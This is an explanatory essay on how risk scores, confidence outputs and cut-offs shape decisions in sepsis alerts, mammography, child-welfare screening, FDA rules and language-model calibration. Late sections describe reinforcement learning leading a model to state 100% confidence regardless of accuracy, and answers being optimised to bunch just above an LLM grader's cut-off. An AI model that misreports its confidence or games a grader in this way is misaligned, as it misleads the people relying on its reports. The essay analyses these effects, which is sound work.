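### From a sepsis score to an alert

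Triage happens once, on arrival, but sepsis-monitoring software repeats its estimate throughout the patient's hospital stay. The best-known example comes from Epic, whose record systems had 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget.

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test from the University of Michigan. At the usual cut-off, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites these figures as the reason for further tests. One flaw was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some alerts gave them no new information.

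Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 66 pieces of information from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means more risk, but the score isn't a probability. When the score passes a cut-off, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Epic suggested starting with a cut-off of 25, but each hospital chooses its own.

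Tuttle and colleagues tracked the scores across 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the software ran without showing staff any alerts. Patients developed sepsis in 1,049 of those stays. At a cut-off of 25, the model would have caught 62% of the sepsis cases, or about 650, and missed about 400. It would also have flagged roughly 3,800 stays without sepsis, or six false alarms for every correct one.

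Even that result overstates the model's performance, because staff respond to individual alerts, not whole stays. Counting by stay records a sepsis case as a success if the score passed 25 at any point in the eight hours before onset, and ignores false alarms earlier in the same stay. Patients without sepsis also went home much sooner, after a median of about five hours compared with nearly seven days, so the software had less time to raise a false alarm about them. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction separately, they found 24 false alarms for each correct one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

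Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours so that staff get fewer of them. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, hardly better than chance. An early false alarm triggers the muting, and the patient may then develop sepsis before alerts resume.

The hospitals in the Boston study used Epic's standard model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied four health systems that had each adjusted the model to their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published rates.

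| Health system | Cut-off | Stays flagged, per 1,000 | Sepsis cases missed, per 1,000 stays | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 190 | 16 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 150 | 26 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 80 | 14 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 50 | 7 | 20% |

A score of 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have had far fewer alerts and caught well under 60% of its cases. A nurse who changes hospitals has to relearn what the same score means.

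The second version performed better than the first at all four sites. At the same 60% sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. But Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second. The second version can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the table doesn't count them as misses.

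A lower cut-off would catch some of the 40% of sepsis cases now missed, but it would also add alerts, and staff already get 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that occurs within the next 12 hours. In laboratory experiments, many people ignored nearly all alarms when fewer than 40% were real, and the share of real alerts is well below 40% in all four hospital systems.

A hospital can make false alarms more tolerable by keeping the first response brief. In the emergency departments in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a high score triggers an alert that interrupts the nurse, and clinicians then hold a short team meeting about the child. Under the expected-cost rule, a few minutes of discussion justify a much lower cut-off than a course of antibiotics would. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of Epic's second version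 but not its effect on patients, so whether it saves lives is still unknown.

### One radiologist or two

Breast screening has better evidence, because researchers in Sweden ran a randomised trial, MASAI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and normally only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*.

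*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports early results of 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. Cutting two readings per scan by 44% leaves about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten scans had only one reader.

The final results concern *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) examines whether the lighter reading led to more of them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates among 105,934 women, and epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the accuracy figures. The first row of the table follows from the next two.

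| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were roughly 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result was enough to show that AI-supported screening is no worse, which was the trial's purpose.

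The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret, because finding harmless cancers also raises it. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. The rest may include cancers that ordinary screening would have caught at the next round, where earlier detection is a real benefit, and cancers that would never have caused trouble.

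MASAI's cut-off works well partly because a score that is too low does limited harm. If a woman with cancer gets a score of 4, a radiologist still reads her scan. The trial therefore supports using a score to allocate radiologists' attention, but it provides much less evidence on letting software clear scans alone. It also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks on the images.

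### Formats for diagnosing skin lesions

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) compared several forms of AI output. About 300 people, most of them doctors, diagnosed images of skin lesions from seven options, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. Some saw a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, others saw a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and others saw similar images with known diagnoses.

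Showing people the seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced people gained most. The single probability and the similar images made no detectable difference.

The task favoured the winning output, though, because participants had to choose among seven diagnoses, and the probability of cancer alone is little help with that choice. If they had only had to decide whether to do a biopsy, the single probability might have been more useful.

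Tschandl and colleagues also tested the effect of AI errors by showing some participants faulty probabilities, which misled people at every level of experience, including experts. So the format that helped most when the AI was right also led people to specific errors when it was wrong, as single recommendations did for physicians choosing sepsis treatments.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues more recently compared answer formats in triage experiments, but they scored the models' answers directly. Nobody has yet shown whether patients would act differently on a single-letter answer than on a paragraph.

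### The Allegheny hotline

American child protection agencies receive more than 3.6 million referrals a year, as Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues note in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. Hotline staff decide which to investigate. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its staff a score for each referral.

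After a worker takes a call, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches the county's records on the family and shows a score from 1 to 20. Like the Colorado tool, it predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. The score is only advice for most families, but for the few that score about 18 or higher it is close to a verdict, because the screen labels the investigation mandatory and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

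A software fault later showed how far staff relied on the tool. For some time it miscalculated part of its input, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low, and nobody at the hotline knew the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should have shown.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it meant asking a supervisor. If two families were both shown as a 19, but the correct score was 19 for one and 9 for the other, workers who relied only on the score would investigate both equally often. The workers in the study also had some evidence of their own, because they had heard the caller's account and could read the records.

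This result is more encouraging than the one from US immigration officers, who kept accepting nearly all of their tool's recommendations to detain. But being less likely to follow a wrong score is far from catching every error. The fault also affected particular inputs rather than occurring at random, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that workers noticed for other reasons.

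Staff also don't all apply the same cut-off to a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior workers in Allegheny chose to investigate more often than junior and temporary workers when referrals had the same characteristics and score.

None of this shows whether children are safer. The best evidence on that is a randomised trial in Colorado by Grimon and Mills, in which giving workers the score reduced children's hospital visits for injuries by roughly 30%.

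### A guideline against risk categories

In its 2022 guideline *Self-harm*, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to sort people who have harmed themselves into low, medium and high risk, either to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide who gets treatment. It also tells them not to use risk scales for these purposes, so replacing the category with a number would not satisfy the guideline.

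The first reason is that the predictions are poor, and a low base rate makes this hard to fix. Suppose that out of 1,000 people treated for self-harm, five will die by suicide within a year, and that a tool labels 200 people "high risk", including three of the five. This is better than chance. But 197 of the 200 "high risk" people will not die by suicide that year, and two of the five deaths will be among people given a reassuring label.

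Sepsis alerts have similar arithmetic, but hospitals use them to add a check for flagged patients, while the others still get their usual care from doctors and nurses. A "low risk" label after self-harm, however, can lead a service to send someone home without help. Everyone in this group already has a reason to get care, and the two people in the example who needed it most would lose it.

NICE wants staff to ask instead what the person needs and what would keep them safe, and to work out with them what makes their risk rise and fall. This takes longer than ticking a box, and a busy service still has to choose whom to see first. But a nurse can judge who needs help tonight from each patient's current condition, much as with ESI. Predicting who will die within a year is a different task, and a category made for judging immediate need shouldn't decide it.

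### How the FDA treats scores and recommendations

In the United States, the format of the output can affect whether a medical tool needs the regulator's approval. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced its 2022 guidance.

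According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the exemption in the FDA's 2022 guidance did not cover software that produced a risk score or a probability. A tool that offered a doctor several options could therefore escape regulation, while one that showed a probability of 35% could not. This is the opposite of the view that a number leaves the decision to the user and a recommendation takes it away.

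The FDA dropped that wording in January 2026. Its new guidance includes a risk score among its examples of software for which the agency will use *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it doesn't intend to apply the device rules. According to McDermott, the example requires the score to be based on data with established relevance to the recommendation.

The FDA will also use enforcement discretion for software that recommends only one course of action, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. But the National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will decide whether only one option is appropriate. The sepsis experts who rated treatments for the 2026 experiment sometimes accepted several for the same patient, so developers may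 find this condition hard to meet.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the revision isn't a fundamental change, because many of the old policies remain. The FDA removed most of the language that ruled out software for urgent decisions but left at least one passage that still does, so the maker of an emergency department tool such as a sepsis alert can't be sure from the guidance alone whether the tool is ruled out.

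## What changes when the output comes from a language model?

A scoring sheet like the PSA's always gives the same case the same score. A language model produces text, so a developer has to choose how to get a score from it, and different methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

### Four ways to get a score

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculate a probability for every possible next token. Developers can get a score from these probabilities or in three other ways.

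| Method | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model is to write this answer at this point | Very little computing, but needs access to the model's probabilities |
| Written number | What the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right | A few extra words |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model gives the same answer when asked again | Several extra answers |
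| Trained classifier | How often answers with a similar internal state were right | Past answers with known results, and access to the internal state |

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 versions of these methods, 16 of which need access that only open models allow.

Researchers mostly test the methods on quiz questions, where the score is the model's *confidence*, the probability that its answer is right. If a model answers "yes" with 70% confidence when asked whether a patient will need intensive care, and that confidence is calibrated, the patient's risk is 70%. But results from quizzes may not carry over to predictions of risk, because the model could have learned the answer to a quiz question, while a patient's future is uncertain to everyone.

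A token probability depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, using five small open models and four sets of questions. The average probability was 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the instructions that had originally produced it. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the confidence numbers the models wrote. Which method looks better therefore depends on the text that precedes the answer when a researcher reads the token probability.

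Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree misses errors that the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to two models, then asked each question three more times. Of the 17 wrong answers, six matched all three repeats. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was about 0.78 for agreement and 0.95 for the confidence numbers the models wrote, partly because three repeats allow only four possible agreement scores. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that sampling methods take roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer, and that classifiers trained on a model's internal state often work poorly on new kinds of question.

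In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on one small open model that they had trained to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured here in percentage points.

| Source of the score | AUC, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, six other tests |
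|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.50 | 37 | 46 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 36 | 42 |
| Simple classifier on the internal state | 0.55 | 10 | 38 |
| Second language model trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 7 | 24 |

The token probability ranked answers best but was badly calibrated. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer's words are almost certain by the time it writes them. The second language model did better on new questions than the simple classifier, but training and running two large models takes a lot of compute.

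### Are written numbers calibrated?

In Meyer and colleagues' test, the written numbers had a calibration error of only 3 to 5 points, but the questions were easy and the models got more than 90% of them right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used a harder test with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% right, and their average written confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. A model that usually writes a high number will look well calibrated on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones, so an agency has to test the model on cases like those the agency handles.

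Models also use few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in their answers to about 3,100 questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those.

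Because of this clustering, the scores work as a few categories that nobody chose, even though they look like a fine scale. The exact cut-off therefore matters far more than it should. If a hospital sent a doctor every answer with a confidence below 95, and then changed the rule to "95 or below", the doctor would have to check another 42% of GPT-5.2's answers.

Dai and Wang measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its accuracy, with 1 as the ideal. Changing the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised this measure slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 0–5 scale was worse than either. A 60–100 scale was also worse than 0–100, because the models kept writing numbers near the top.

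A developer with access to token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this method. For example, if the model has a 60% chance of writing a confidence in the nineties and a 40% chance of writing one in the fifties, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79, although the model would most likely have written a number in the nineties.

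Rewording the request also changes the number. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent words, 4% to 9% of the scores crossed a cut-off of 0.8. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. When the researchers asked about each of four options separately, the confidences added up to more than 100% on average, even though only one option could be right. A doctor who asked about each possible diagnosis separately could not treat the percentages as shares of a whole.

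A language model may sometimes express its uncertainty more accurately in words than in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it used words. This result comes from one model, and people still interpret such words differently.

### Why training pushes models towards a verdict

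Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits this argument to Kalai and colleagues, who point out that most benchmarks score answers the same way.

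If developers train a screener by rewarding correct labels, they also set its cut-off at 50%, because answering "low" whenever the risk is below that level maximizes the expected reward. But users who consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm need a cut-off of 10%.

The reward also ignores any confidence the model writes, so nothing discourages it from writing 100% every time. The small model that Damani and colleagues trained this way seems to have done almost exactly that. It got 63% of the familiar questions right, and its written confidence had an AUC of 0.50, a Brier score of 0.37 and a calibration error of 37 points, which is what always writing 100% would produce. The calibration error on these questions fell from 53 points during training, but only because the model got more answers right. On the six other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 40 points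 to 46.

The type of training affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one model in three ways on the same data. The average calibration error was 3.4 points after training on example answers and 13.5 points after reinforcement learning. Training on preferences between answers had a similar effect to reinforcement learning.

Developers can correct this by including the confidence in the reward. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to someone who reports the true probability, and the Brier score is one such rule. Damani and colleagues used the reward

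R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model writes. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)² = p² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. If the model has a 35% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.12 for writing 35% and -0.30 for writing 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

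Not every proper scoring rule would work here. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic rule, the same answer with 35% confidence would lose 0.30 on average (using natural logarithms). The model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Training with the Brier term reduced the calibration error on familiar questions from 37 points to 3, while accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62%. On the other tests, the error fell from 46 points to 21, which is still far too large for a doctor who wants to act on any risk above 10%.

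The same approach can work for categories if each one stands for a probability. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that when a model can write only a few values, a suitable reward favours one of the two on either side of the true probability. For example, if the choices are 10%, 50% and 90% and the true probability is 35%, the Brier score favours 50%. In practice, training may not achieve this. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that when models wrote their confidence before any reasoning, the confidence values collapsed to a handful early in training and never recovered.

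### Which scale should a model grader use?

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers or screen text for risks. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on three scales. The table shows how closely the average model rating matched the average human rating, on an agreement measure where 1 means identical ratings.

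| Scale | Agreement with people | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

These results favour 0–5, but they don't necessarily favour fewer categories. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so 0–5 allowed more than six possible scores. The middle scale did worst, so a narrower range wasn't always better. The best scale also varied by task. Agreement was highest with 0–100 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, and with 0–10 for grading chatbot answers. The results don't contradict Dai and Wang's preference for 0–20 over 0–5, because Dai and Wang allowed only whole numbers and measured a model's confidence in its own answers.

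The task affected stability more than the scale did. When a model graded the same items on all three scales, its ratings agreed at 0.95 on average for toxic language but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, where the least stable model scored 0.48. On summaries, the human panel's ratings had a reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the models. Averaging ratings from twelve people removes more noise than averaging ratings from six models, but that explains only part of the gap.

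Asking a model a yes-or-no question may be no more reliable than asking it for a score. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), three models from different companies judged 1,200 AI-written replies to patients' questions. For each of six risks, they reported whether it was present and rated its severity from 0 to 5. The table shows how far they agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

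| Risk in the reply | Present or absent | Severity, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dosage | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Urgency of care | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Drugs that should not be combined | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction to start, stop or change treatment | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claim | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| High-alert medication | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For every risk, agreement was almost the same in the two formats, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about whether the risk was present. A hospital would not have resolved that disagreement by replacing the severity scale with a yes-or-no flag.

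Doshi argues that the judges agreed on risks they could recognise from the wording and disagreed on those that required clinical judgment. This may be only part of the explanation, since the instructions listed high-alert drugs and phrases that count as hedging, and alpha tends to be low when a category is rare. A developer who combined the six ratings into one would hide which ratings had low agreement. Doshi's overall score, which is the highest severity given to any risk, has an alpha of 0.48. Even the alpha of 0.71 shows only that the judges agreed with one another, because clinicians had not yet checked their ratings.

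### What happens near a grader's cut-off

In an invented example, a developer keeps only the answers that a grader scores at 80 or above. The grader's scores vary randomly around the score each answer deserves, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer can submit one answer, or write ten equally good versions and keep the one with the highest score.

| Score the answer deserves | Chance that one version passes | Chance that the best of ten passes |
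|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 75 | 16% | 82% |
| 85 | 84% | Almost 100% |

Choosing the best of ten helps most with answers just below the cut-off of 80. It raises their scores to 80 or more without improving the answers, so a score just above the cut-off becomes weaker evidence of quality.

Training against the same grader has a similar effect. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, an answer that scores 65 almost never earns a reward, and one that scores 85 has little left to gain. Training pushes hardest on answers near 80, where a small change in wording can turn a fail into a pass. Unless really improving an answer is as easy as rewording it, scores will bunch just above the cut-off, as they did for Colombian families and New York students.

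Bunching is harder to detect with a model grader, because the grader already gives some scores more often than others. A developer could compare the scores with those the same grader gives to text that nobody had optimised, much as Camacho and Conover compared Colombia's official records with household surveys. Rewarding the score itself, rather than whether it reaches 80, would remove the incentive to stop there, but it would also reward answers that exploit the grader's errors at every other score.

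### How people read a model's confidence

Most chatbot users never see a confidence score, so they judge the chatbot's reliability from its words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

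People overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' token probabilities were a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then had the models write explanations with low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the token probability, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Three verbal categories were enough to help, as long as they reflected a reasonable score. The original error may be a different size in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The models are also old now.

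*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this concern beyond English. It argues that the danger depends on whether people act on the answer, so measuring a model's calibration is not enough.

Professionals may respond differently to an output when they can check its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no help. GPT-4 gave the others a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

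| AI output | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Radiologists who were given the list were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice, even though the list showed alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Length alone doesn't explain the advantage of step-by-step reasoning, because the lists were slightly longer.

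Some of that advantage came from better advice, since the AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy. It was no longer statistically significant when they used only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases and removed some where the AI's help mattered most. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format. None of the formats included a probability, so the experiment can't show whether a number would have helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses.

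### A flag that did not lead to a referral

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. *Transparency and content moderation* explains that OpenAI uses classifiers and reasoning models, among other tools, to find possible violations, and that staff may review what these tools flag. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. According to O'Leary, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

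About eight months later, police allege, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The automated system had therefore flagged the right account, and the case was missed at the stricter cut-off for a police referral.

O'Leary says OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a chat. The company would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also promised to reassess its automated thresholds periodically. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* now gives the standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with mental health and behavioural experts helping assess difficult cases.

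The new standard would have caught this case, but that doesn't show whether it is set at the right level. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter how many accounts the system flags, how many of them OpenAI would refer to the police under the new standard, or how many of those users would have harmed anyone. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how many innocent people OpenAI would report for each attacker it identifies. O'Leary also doesn't say whether the reviewers saw a score, a category or only the conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether a different output might have changed their decision.
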